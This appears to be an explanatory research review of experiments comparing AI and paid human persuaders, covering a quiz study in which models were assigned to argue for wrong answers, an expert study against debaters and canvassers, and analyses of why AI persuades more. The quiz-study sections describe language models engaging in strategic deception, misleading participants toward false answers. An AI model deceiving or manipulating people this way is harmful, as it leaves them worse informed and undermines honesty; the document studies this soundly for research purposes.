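# AI against paid human persuaders: experiments in honest and deceptive persuasion

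## What the experiments compare, and what was known before them

Experiments on AI persuasion measure how much a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people think or do by talking with them. To judge how well the model does, researchers compare it with human persuaders. Since 2025 they have used people who earn money when they persuade, and the models have mostly outperformed them.

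Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, hired online workers to persuade other online workers to choose particular quiz answers, and paid the persuaders when they succeeded. For each question, the persuader, human or AI, was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer, so persuaders sometimes had to deceive. This report calls this experiment the quiz study.

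Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, went looking for stronger humans. Besides ordinary online workers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament, they recruited champion debaters and professional charity canvassers. These persuaders argued for policies or asked for donations, and nobody told them, or the AI, to deceive. Call this the expert study. (The teams overlap: Luke Hewitt and Ben Tappin are authors of both papers.)

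The study that included deception used ordinary people, and the study that used skilled people didn't instruct anyone to deceive. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because results from one study don't necessarily apply to the other.

### Terms and measures

Liu and colleagues define persuasion as communication that shapes, reinforces or changes people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. By this definition, a persuader can succeed with someone who already agreed. Jones and Bergen (2024) review research on persuasion and deception by language models in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. They count influence as persuasion only if it appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making and the person could in principle resist it, which rules out coercion. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which argues openly from reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which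 covertly exploits weak spots in how someone decides. They define deception as manipulation that works by giving someone false beliefs. They admit that the line between rational and manipulative persuasion may not be sharp, since a persuader can mislead with carefully selected true facts.

The *persuader* is the human or AI trying to change the other party, and the *persuadee* is the person on the receiving end (in the quiz study, the quiz taker). The two studies use three outcomes between them:

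- Answers chosen. The quiz study counts the share of questions on which the persuadee picked the answer the persuader argued for. This is the compliance rate.
- Attitudes. In most of the expert study, persuadees rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before the conversation and again after it.
- Money given. In the expert study's last experiment, persuadees had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to a charity. One percentage point is one penny.

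All three are closer to real influence than the common shortcut of asking people how persuasive a message seems. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that such ratings may overestimate how much a message persuades.

Measuring a persuader's effect also requires a control group, which shows what would have happened without the persuader. Suppose that 100 people answer a two-option question alone, and 60 get it right. Another 100 answer after chatting with someone who argues for the right answer, and 72 get it right. The effect is 72 − 60 = 12 percentage points. It is also a 20 per cent increase, because 12 is a fifth of 60, and confusing the two measures can easily make an effect sound bigger than it is. A third group of 100 chats with someone who argues for the wrong answer, and 50 get it right, which is 10 points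 below the control group.

In the same made-up example, the compliance rates are 72 per cent for the honest persuader and 50 per cent for the deceptive one. Most of that gap comes from how people answer on their own. Without any persuasion, 60 per cent choose the right answer and 40 per cent the wrong one, so a persuader who typed nothing would have had those compliance rates. Measured against the control group, the honest persuader raised compliance by 12 percentage points and the deceptive one by 10.

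When a study measures attitudes, people may rate the same policy slightly differently the second time, and a friendly chat on any topic might make them more agreeable. To account for both, the expert study used an *active control*, a group that chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. If the persuadees' average rating rises from 50 to 62 and the active control's rises from 50 to 52, the persuasive impact is 10 points. The quiz study's control group took the quiz without any conversation, so that study can't separate the effect of the persuader's arguments from the effect of having a chat partner. This doesn't affect the comparison between AI and human persuaders, since both chatted with participants.

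### Why pay the humans, and why test deception separately

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work may have inflated the AI's apparent lead by comparing it with humans who had no reason to try. An online worker on a flat fee earns the same for one lazy line as for a careful argument, whereas a model writes a full reply every time. Paying for success gives people a reason to try but does not make them good at persuading, so the expert study also recruited for skill. The quiz study also paid its quiz takers for correct answers, so that they earned less if they were misled.

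Honest and deceptive persuasion need separate tests, partly because of the baseline problem above and partly because the tasks differ. Someone arguing for the right answer can cite real evidence and is helped by what the persuadee already knows, while someone arguing for the wrong answer has to overcome that knowledge with evidence that is invented or selectively chosen. A persuader could be good at one task and bad at the other, and an average over both would hide this. The consequences also differ, because honest persuasion on a factual question leaves people better informed and deceptive persuasion leaves them worse informed.

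Jones and Bergen use the term *strategic deception* for a system that can produce true output but selectively produces false output when instructions or rewards favour it. A model that argues for the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to the next, as instructed, fits that description whether or not it has beliefs or intentions. The definition applies only where there is a fact to get wrong, which is the main reason the quiz study used questions with known answers. A persuader may use false claims to argue for a policy such as a tax rise, but nobody can score the position itself as a lie.

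### Earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders

Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and human communicators. AI was worse at shaping what people intended to do, but not detectably worse at shaping perceptions, attitudes or actual behaviour. The AI in these experiments included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. The paper appeared in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it is better evidence about older systems than about current ones.

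The earlier work most similar to the two main studies is a set of debates with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 debates involving 900 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant rated a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The software then assigned them a side at random, regardless of their opinion. Over about ten minutes, the participant wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion against an opponent on the other side, then rated the proposition again.

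The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw a short profile of the participant listing gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The experiment combined these two variables with three groups of topics, from weakly to strongly held opinions, for a total of 12 conditions with 50 debates each.

Participants could argue either side, so Salvi and colleagues reversed the ratings of those assigned to argue in favour, changing a rating A to 6 − A. A higher number then always meant a view closer to the opponent's position. They compared the odds of a higher rating after the debate, using debates between two humans without profiles as the reference.

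| Opponent | Change in odds of ending closer to the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The headline odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive than a human 64.4 per cent of the time. The intervals for the other two rows include zero, so neither GPT-4 without a profile nor a human with one differed detectably from the reference.

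The table does not establish whether the personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. The original paper concluded that it did, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) retreats from that conclusion and reports a calculation error in the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the profile. The corrected difference is +48.7 per cent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent (P = 0.07, where the paper had given 0.04). GPT-4 with a profile still beat the humans.

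The human side of this experiment was also weak in the way described above. Participants received €2.50 for taking part and were asked to be as persuasive as possible, but they earned nothing extra for changing someone's mind. In every condition except GPT-4 with a profile, people tended to move away from their opponent's position and towards the side they had just spent ten minutes defending. So the humans GPT-4 beat were, on average, not persuading their opponents at all. Writing arguments for one side may harden people's views by itself, but everyone in the experiment debated, so there is no control group to show how much. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, because it was instructed to write only one or two sentences per stage, and the humans wrote more text than it did.

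Hölbling and colleagues later pooled studies comparing humans only with language models. Seven studies with 17,422 participants met their criteria, including these GPT-4 debates and an early version of the quiz study. The average difference in persuasiveness was again close to zero (g = 0.02, or one-fiftieth of a standard deviation). But chance could not explain about 76 per cent of the variation between results, so the average is a poor guide to any single study. Five of the twelve estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Model, format and subject together accounted for most of the variation, though with only twelve estimates, much of that fit could be due to luck. The search for studies ended in May 2025, a year before the expert study finished.

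### Winning a debate is not the same as changing a mind

Other researchers built AI to debate people. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes Project Debater, which IBM began building in 2012. The system used separate components, rather than a single language model, to search about 400 million newspaper articles for arguments, match rebuttals to the opponent's speech and assemble the text. In February 2019 it argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes would win.

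This scoring rule does count changed minds, but it favoured Natarajan. Before the debate, 79 per cent of the audience supported subsidies and 13 per cent opposed them, so Project Debater could win over at most 21 per cent of the room, while Natarajan could win over up to 87 per cent. Partly for this reason, the researchers relied on readers' ratings instead. Across 78 topics, readers rated the system's opening speeches above those from every other automatic method and somewhat below those of expert human debaters. Slonim and colleagues concluded that humans still prevailed in debate.

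Five years later, a general-purpose model had roughly caught up with human debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five raters judged it without knowing the debaters' identities. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time (presumably a count of individual verdicts, since 100 debates can't produce that figure) and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average performance score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality.

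The 51.2 per cent figure reflects judgements of who argued better, so it does not mean "about as persuasive as an expert". A judge can pick a winner without changing their own view. The verdict is also relative, because two equally matched debaters will each win half the time whether they both shift the audience's views a lot or hardly at all. And a debater faces an opponent who attacks every claim, whereas the persuadee in a one-to-one chat has only their own knowledge to set against the persuader's case.

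Belluzzo and colleagues also asked raters for their own view before and after. Raters tended to shift towards the side they had named as winner, whether that side was the model or a human. This links the two measures but doesn't show which influenced the other. A good performance may have changed the raters' minds, or raters may have named a side as winner because they had come to agree with it.

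The evidence is mixed on how people respond when they guess that they are dealing with a machine. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that models could sway both the people debating them and the audience, but that suspecting an AI made people more critical of its arguments. In the GPT-4 debates, however, Salvi and colleagues found that participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position, though perhaps they guessed "AI" because the arguments were good.

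## Choosing, paying and preparing the human persuaders

A result like "AI is more persuasive than humans" depends heavily on which humans took part. Belluzzo and colleagues observed that most earlier evidence came from single messages, weak human opponents or both. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* describes an earlier test that did use persuasion experts. It had 4,955 participants, and GPT-4 wrote political messages in the style of an American party's supporters. Its messages were about as persuasive as the experts' messages, and more so on some issues. But these were written messages, so the experts couldn't answer objections or adapt to the person they were addressing.

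Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations, and they tested four groups of humans with increasingly strong claims to be good at persuasion. Random laypeople, selected laypeople and elite debaters took part in Study 1 of the expert study, and professional canvassers took part in Study 3. (Study 2 coached the debaters and slowed down the AI, and Study 4 measured donations.)

### The four groups

The random laypeople were 132 Prolific workers recruited to match the UK population. They earned £12 an hour, and the most persuasive tenth received another £10. Hackenburg and colleagues modelled these terms on the quiz study, so this group most closely matches that study's human persuaders.

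The selected laypeople came from the same kind of pool, but they won their places in a tournament. The idea came from forecasting, where researchers have found "superforecasters" who consistently predict events better than their peers. Some ordinary people might be unusually good at persuasion too. To find them, the researchers had 1,154 Prolific workers hold 9,475 conversations with 2,634 persuadees, in four elimination rounds over three weeks. The task and chat software were the same as in Study 1. After each round, the researchers estimated how persuasive each worker had been and advanced the best. Workers learned whether they had advanced, but not how much they had changed anyone's mind. The researchers then invited roughly the top tenth to Study 1, and 87 took part.

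A tournament like this rewards luck as well as skill. The workers averaged only about eight conversations each, so someone who happened to meet several easily swayed people would have looked talented. The 87 were therefore probably not the 87 best persuaders among the 1,154. This luck doesn't inflate the group's score in Study 1, because that score comes entirely from new conversations.

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition. Four were world champions and eleven continental champions, and they had competed for an average of 8.9 years. Hackenburg and colleagues chose debaters because earlier research had found that conversations full of facts and arguments are especially effective at changing people's views on policy, and debaters train to produce both quickly.

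The debaters also chose the issues, by discussing the options and voting for the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively. Everyone else, including the AI, then argued for the same positions. The debaters had three weeks' notice, and the researchers paid them for their research, which took about eight hours each on average. They also held about five practice conversations with real persuadees, to get used to the software and to how Prolific participants respond.

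The canvassers were the only group who persuaded people for a living. All 19 worked for a UK fundraising firm, and they had held a median of about 10,000 conversations on behalf of various causes. They saw the issues a week in advance.

| | Random laypeople | Selected laypeople | Elite debaters | Canvassers (Study 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaders | 132 | 87 | 56 | 19 |
| Conversations | 1,108 | 993 | 1,030 | 975 |
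| Hourly pay | £12 | £24 | £30 | £140 |
| Prizes | £10 each for the top 10% | £1,000, £750, £500 and £250 for the top four | Same as selected laypeople | Same as selected laypeople |
| Average bonus per conversation | None | About £8 | About £8.50 | None |
| Notice | None | 4 days | 21 days | 7 days |
| Paid research | None | None | About 8 hours | None |
| Live practice | None | 3 hours (13 conversations, all in the tournament) | 1.5 hours (about 5 conversations) | None |

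For each conversation, persuaders earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as effective as the AI would earn £7.50. This gave everyone a reason to do better, including people with no realistic chance of finishing in the top four. Selected laypeople earned an average of £86 in bonuses, and debaters earned an average of £159.

Prizes and bonuses, which depended on persuading people, are a better measure of each group's incentive than hourly pay. They came to about 12p per conversation for random laypeople, £10 for selected laypeople, £11 for debaters and £2.60 for canvassers. Canvassers had by far the highest hourly pay, but they received nearly all of their money whether or not they changed anyone's mind. However, four of the 19 canvassers would win a prize, so each had a much better chance of winning one than a debater did.

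### What happened in Studies 1 and 3

The persuadees also came from Prolific, and they didn't know whether they were talking with a human or an AI. They rated a policy position before and after the conversation, and each rating was the average of their answers to three questions. The persuader always argued for the position. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six turns, with each turn consisting of one message from the persuadee and one reply.

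The ten positions were all about UK policy, and each mentioned a drawback. One was that the UK should abolish the two-child benefit cap "even if it increases welfare spending". Others concerned keeping the monarchy, admitting more immigrants, banning social media for under-16s and raising the state pension age. The drawback makes the test a little harder for the persuader, because every persuadee reads an objection before the conversation starts.

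In the expert study's experiments on attitudes, the AI persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. The researchers instructed every model to persuade mainly by providing information, because earlier research had found that this strategy changed attitudes most effectively. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the two Claude models were the most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that Opus 4.6 consistently performed best. The results below are averages across the models, so the best model's lead over the humans was presumably larger than these averages show.

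| Human group | Persuasive impact, in points (95% confidence interval) | AI's lead, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Adding the two columns gives the AI's impact, about 12.9 points. The AI changed people's attitudes about one and a half times as much as the debaters did and nearly three times as much as the random laypeople did. The interval for its smallest lead starts at 3.1 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

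The paper also reports a larger lead over the debaters, 6.0 points, when Study 3 is left out, because the AI did somewhat better in Studies 1 and 2. The table's figure of 4.6 points pools all three studies and is the more cautious estimate.

All four human groups persuaded people, unlike the humans in the earlier GPT-4 debates, so the AI's lead can't be explained by the humans failing to persuade anyone.

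The differences between the human groups are less certain. Debaters clearly outperformed random laypeople, but the intervals for debaters, selected laypeople and canvassers overlap so much that their order could easily change if the experiment were repeated. There is no sign that the canvassers' thousands of professional conversations made them better at this task than amateurs who had done well in an online tournament.

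The AI's average lead over the human persuaders was a few points on a 100-point scale, but the AI was also more likely to get people to change sides. Among persuadees in Studies 1 and 2 who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting the position, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent in the human groups.

In the same two studies, the AI outperformed the humans on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points, so the debaters' vote produced no topic on which humans drew level. Hackenburg and colleagues also divided persuadees by 14 characteristics into 49 subgroups, and found a statistically significant AI lead in 45 of them. The lead was larger among people who started out less favourable to the position. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial attitudes, against 3.7 points for someone three-quarters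 of the way up. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since a person who starts at 85 can't move up by more than 15. The lead was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points against 5.4.

### Looking for exceptional individuals

A group average could hide a few people who are as persuasive as the AI, or more so. To look for them, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasive impact of each individual in Studies 1 and 2. They had 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters returned for Study 2 after coaching and so received a second estimate. None of the 318 exceeded the AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. (The AI's figure is higher here than the 12.9 above because it leaves out Study 3.)

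The statistical model behind these estimates pulls each person's result towards the average of their group, a correction called shrinkage. It is needed because the random laypeople held only about eight conversations each, too few to judge a person's skill reliably. If two of a persuader's eight partners happened to be open to changing their minds, the persuader's average could be very high. Shrinkage allows for the fact that most people with extreme results over a few conversations would get more ordinary results if they tried again.

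How far the model pulls someone depends on how many conversations they had, how much the results of single conversations vary and how much persuaders really differ in skill. The weight that the model gives to a person's own results is

weight = (variance in skill) / (variance in skill + variance between conversations / number of conversations)

Suppose that persuaders' skill has a standard deviation of 2 points and that the results of single conversations have a standard deviation of 15. With eight conversations, the weight is 4 / (4 + 225/8), or about 0.12. Someone whose raw average is 16 points above the group's therefore gets an estimate only 2 points above it. With 25 conversations, which is about what each coached debater had, the weight rises to 0.31 and the same raw result gives an estimate nearly 5 points above the group's. (These numbers are invented, but they show how strong the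 correction can be.)

In the actual study, the correction seems to have been very strong. The coached debaters as a group had an impact of 9.7 points, and the best individual estimate, for one of those debaters, was only 0.2 points higher. When individual estimates stay this close to their group averages, and every group average is well below the AI's, the individual estimates are almost certain to fall below the AI's too. The finding that none of the 318 individuals exceeded the AI therefore adds less to the group comparison than it first appears to.

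Hackenburg and colleagues also used the model to estimate the chance that a new persuader from each group would outperform the AI. It was below 0.1 per cent for every group. This estimate assumes that skill follows a bell curve within each group, and a bell curve fitted to a few hundred people does not reliably predict how often exceptional persuaders occur.

The researchers then repeated the analysis without the correction. Three of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by enough to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. If all 318 people had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 (5 per cent) would have passed by luck. Three is far fewer, so Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence that anyone was better than the AI.

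This conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison with 16 doesn't show that all three were just lucky. Most of the persuaders were clearly weaker than the AI, and a weaker persuader is less likely to pass the threshold by luck, so the expected number of lucky results is below 16, though it's hard to say by how much. One of the three could have been as good as the AI. To find out, the experimenters could invite all three back for, say, 100 more conversations each and count only the new results.

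The canvassers were not among the 318, although they averaged about 51 conversations each, which makes their individual results the most reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues report that adding them to the analysis did not change its conclusions.

### How good a test of human persuasion this was

The human persuaders in the expert study were much stronger opponents than those in earlier experiments. But the design can't show why some groups did better than others, because the groups differed in several ways at once. The debaters had 3.6 points more persuasive impact than random laypeople. They also had more experience of arguing, higher pay, larger bonuses, time to prepare, some practice and a say in the choice of issues. Any one of these differences could account for most of the gap.

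The 2.5-point difference between random and selected laypeople also has several possible causes. The tournament may have found more talented people, but they had also practised for three hours, were paid twice as much per hour and knew that every conversation could earn them a bonus.

The effect of the incentives alone is unknown. Measuring it would require randomly assigning similar people to a flat fee or a bonus and keeping everything else the same. This matters for the argument that earlier studies underestimated humans by not paying them for success. The expert study shows that well-paid, well-prepared humans still lose to the AI, but not how much the money improved their performance. The canvassers' results don't isolate the effect either, because the canvassers had the highest hourly pay and a fairly small reward for persuading, and differed from the other groups in many other ways.

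There is also a reason to think that the bonuses did less than they could have. During Study 1, the persuaders received no feedback on how persuasive they had been. A debater could want very much to earn £15 per conversation without knowing which of two approaches was working. In a real job, a fundraiser or salesperson finds out at the end of most conversations whether they have succeeded, and can adjust. (The debaters did get feedback in Study 2, but their improvement was not statistically significant.)

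Some rules of the chat made the task harder for humans. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use text written by an AI, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A debater who had spent eight hours researching the issues had to retype every fact in each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans down compared with settings where they can paste prepared answers. The AI's instructions also gave it an advantage, because they drew on earlier research into which strategies work best. The debaters saw those instructions only during the coaching for Study 2. Tiredness doesn't seem to have been a problem, since the human persuaders often held several conversations in a row without becoming less effective.

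The format also suited some of the experts badly. Canvassers normally talk to people aloud, and much of their skill may lie in their tone of voice or in reading a face. They usually ask for money or support for a cause, but in Study 3 they had to argue about pensions and the monarchy. Competitive debaters also mainly speak, and they try to impress judges rather than change an opponent's mind. It's unclear how much the humans lost by having to type. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found political video had only a small advantage over text, and another study in which skilled, non-judgemental listening during video conversations didn't make people more persuasive. Neither tested professional canvassers against an AI.

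Every persuader was also a stranger to the persuadee. Outside experiments, people often change their minds because of someone they know, such as a friend, a doctor or a colleague who has usually been right. An anonymous text chat removes this influence. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts.

The study left out many kinds of professional persuader, including salespeople, negotiators and politicians. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, accepts that the AI won these experiments but describes their set-ups as "quite contrived". Linch's best guess is that AI is more persuasive overall than the median human but less persuasive than the median professional doing their own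 job, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. Linch ranks the very best human persuaders higher still, giving Henry Kissinger's diplomacy and Bill Clinton's political conversations as examples.

Linch's lower estimate conflicts with the expert study less than it seems to, because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly. The definition includes building relationships, holding people's attention and influencing a whole population, and a model could be excellent at 14-minute text conversations but mediocre at these. Linch's main reason for the estimate is that AI persuasion seems to have affected the world less than professional-level ability would suggest. This is fairly weak evidence about ability, because the effect also depends on how often anyone uses AI to persuade and whether people agree to talk to it.

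The point about untested professions is stronger. A salesperson can decide which customers are worth more time, offer a discount and call again next week. A negotiator can give up one demand to win another, and a politician can draw on years of public loyalty. The humans in the expert study couldn't use any of these methods, because they had one short conversation with a stranger and could offer only arguments.

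## Finding out why the AI persuades more

The AI in the expert study beat every group of humans it faced, perhaps because it had better arguments or perhaps because it wrote more. In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by teaching the debaters how the AI argued and by making some of the AI persuaders write as little and as slowly as a debater does.

### Coaching the debaters

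Of the 56 debaters, 43 came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their conversations from Study 1, now marked with how far each persuadee's attitude had moved. At any point in a conversation, they could see what the AI would have written in their place. Then they argued for the same policy positions again, with the same prizes and bonuses on offer. Across both studies, they had about 16 hours of paid preparation and seven hours of live practice.

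After coaching, the human persuaders wrote messages that were about 10 words (19 per cent) longer and made about 1.6 (54 per cent) more fact-checkable claims per conversation. A fact-checkable claim is any statement, true or false, that someone could check against evidence. But their persuasive impact rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to +2.5), so chance could account for the whole gain. The AI still led by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7).

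In Study 1 the AI had led the debaters by 6.0 points, so the gap shrank by 1.9. This overstates the coaching's effect, because the debaters improved by only 1.0 point, about half of that. The rest presumably comes from small differences between the AI's results in the two studies. Study 2 had no uncoached debaters for comparison, so some of the debaters' improvement could come from arguing the same issues a second time.

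The coaching didn't close the gap, but eight hours may be too short to change habits formed over nearly nine years of competitive debating. The result therefore doesn't show that people can't learn from the AI.

### Slowing the AI down

The debaters could copy the AI's approach but not its speed. In Study 1, they wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues call how fast a persuader produces text its *throughput*. In 1,396 of the Study 2 conversations, they used a *constrained AI*, which they held to roughly human throughput by aiming for an average of 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

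The delay was easy to control. The software drew a waiting time for each message from a bell curve with its extremes cut off. Length was harder, because the models followed instructions about word counts only loosely, and some regularly wrote too much while others wrote too little. The researchers therefore reset the length they asked each model for every day, so that its average over the whole experiment would end up close to the debaters'. The rule was

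requested length = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed.

Suppose E is 51 words, 40 per cent of the conversations are complete and the model has averaged 60 words. The researchers would ask for (51 − 0.4 × 60) / (1 − 0.4) = 27 / 0.6 = 45 words. If the model averaged 45 words over the rest, its final average would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51. If it instead averaged 50 words over the next 30 per cent of conversations, its running average would be 55.7 and the requested length would fall to (51 − 0.7 × 55.7) / 0.3, or about 40.

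The constrained AI averaged 55 words, perhaps because a model that always overshoots will end up somewhat above the target. The rule matches only the average length, so a single message could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

The constraint eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to +1.6). The unconstrained AI beat the constrained AI by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5). The software randomly assigned persuadees to the two versions, so the constraint must have caused this drop.

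| | Unconstrained AI | Constrained AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds per reply | Under 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Words per conversation (rough) | 1,900 | 350 | 280 |
| Claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 | About 4.6 |
| Lead over coached debaters, in points | 4.1 | 0.0 | – |

(The words per conversation are words per message multiplied by turns. The debaters' claims follow from the coaching result: if 1.6 more claims was a 54 per cent increase, they went from about 3 to about 4.6.)

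The table also rules out the explanation that the AI persuades more by keeping people talking for longer. The constrained AI lost its lead even though its conversations had almost as many turns as the unconstrained AI's.

Even when limited to human speed, the AI matched the coached debaters, the strongest human group in the study, who had weeks to prepare. Random laypeople had only about half the debaters' impact, so the constrained AI would probably have beaten them by a wide margin. Throughput can therefore explain the AI's lead over the debaters, but its lead over laypeople must also come from something else, such as knowing more about the issues.

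### Did the number of claims make the difference?

The constraint changed at least three things at once: messages became shorter, persuadees had to wait for them, and the number of claims fell by two-thirds. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of claims matters most. They think speed helps the AI by letting it fit more facts and arguments into a conversation.

Some of their evidence comes from the persuadees, who rated their partner after each conversation. The constraint lowered ratings of the partner's arguments, and of how much persuadees felt they had learned, by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and persuadees rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more humanlike. If the long waits had made the AI less persuasive by annoying people, enjoyment should have fallen most.

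The researchers also counted claims across 13 conditions in Studies 1 and 2, made up of the four human groups and various versions of the AI. Conditions with more claims had more persuasive impact, and the number of claims could account for 89 per cent of the variation between the 13 averages (R² = 0.89). The count is on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 should help as much as going from 20 to 40. The number of claims was also more closely related to impact than the number of words was.

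Finally, the researchers estimated how far AI and human persuaders would differ if they made the same number of claims. With the constrained AI excluded, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive (interval −3.0 to +1.1), so the AI's lead was no longer detectable.

There is no sign that other approaches worked better than facts for the human persuaders. In 71 per cent of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the persuadee's values or careful listening than on information. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on information, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

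These results fit the claims explanation but are not strong proof of it. An R² of 0.89 across 13 averages doesn't mean that the number of claims would predict the result of a single conversation nearly as well, because averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of the random variation. The conditions also differed in much more than the number of claims, including the persuaders' experience and preparation. The fit among humans alone was equally close, but with only four groups, chance would produce a fit that good about 6 per cent of the time even if there were no real relationship.

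Adjusting for claims has a similar problem. The AI averaged 37 claims and the debaters 3 to 5, so a human can have matched the AI's typical number in only a few conversations. The estimate therefore relies on the logarithmic curve to predict how persuasive such a human would be. Adjusting for almost anything else that separates the AI from humans this sharply, such as message length, might make the gap disappear too. The interval also includes a 3-point AI lead at equal numbers of claims, which is half its original lead over the debaters.

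The constrained AI's results don't fit the simplest version of the explanation, in which only the number of claims matters. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12, about 1.6 halvings, made it 4.2 points less persuasive, or 2.6 points per halving. The coached debaters made 4.6 claims, a further 1.4 halvings, so on that explanation they should have been about 3.6 points less persuasive than the constrained AI. They were about equally persuasive, and the interval rules out a gap anywhere near that large. The same mismatch appears when Hackenburg and colleagues add the constrained AI to their comparison at equal numbers of claims. Humans are then 1.4 points more persuasive than the AI, though the interval just includes zero (−0.1 to +3.0).

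One possible reason is that a claim is more persuasive with an explanation. The constrained AI used about 29 words per claim, while the unconstrained AI used about 52 and the coached debaters about 60. Fitting 12 claims into so little text may have left the constrained AI little room to explain them. The debaters may also have picked claims that answered what the persuadee had just said.

Another possibility is that length and speed themselves matter, since the constraint equalized both. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary length, delay and the number of claims independently. For example, they could have the AI send 50-word messages instantly, or 300-word messages that tell a story with hardly any claims.

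Even if the number of claims does matter, the expert study's data can't show why. Each claim might add a little persuasion. Alternatively, a persuader who makes 37 claims may be more likely to hit on the one that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may not weigh the claims at all, and just take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

### Changing the AI's instructions and training

A better way to test the effect of claims is to change how many the AI makes without slowing it down. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; "the Levers study" below) came close to this in an earlier experiment, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. *Science* published the study later in 2025, and the expert study took its instructions to persuade with information from it. The Levers study had no human persuaders, so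 it can't show why AI beats humans, but it can show what makes one AI more persuasive than another.

The set-up was much like the expert study's, with attitude ratings before and after each conversation and a control group. The three experiments covered 707 political positions in more than 91,000 conversations.

Each conversation used one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. The most basic told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to present facts and evidence, tell stories, show that other people agree, appeal to the participant's moral values, or draw out the participant's views before arguing (called deep canvassing). Another used methods from parliamentary debates, and the last described all these strategies and let the model choose.

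The instructions to use facts and evidence worked best, with an impact of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instructions, which gave no strategy. Moral appeals and deep canvassing, which researchers on human persuasion recommend, did worse than the basic instructions.

The Levers study also changed the models themselves and what they knew about the participant.

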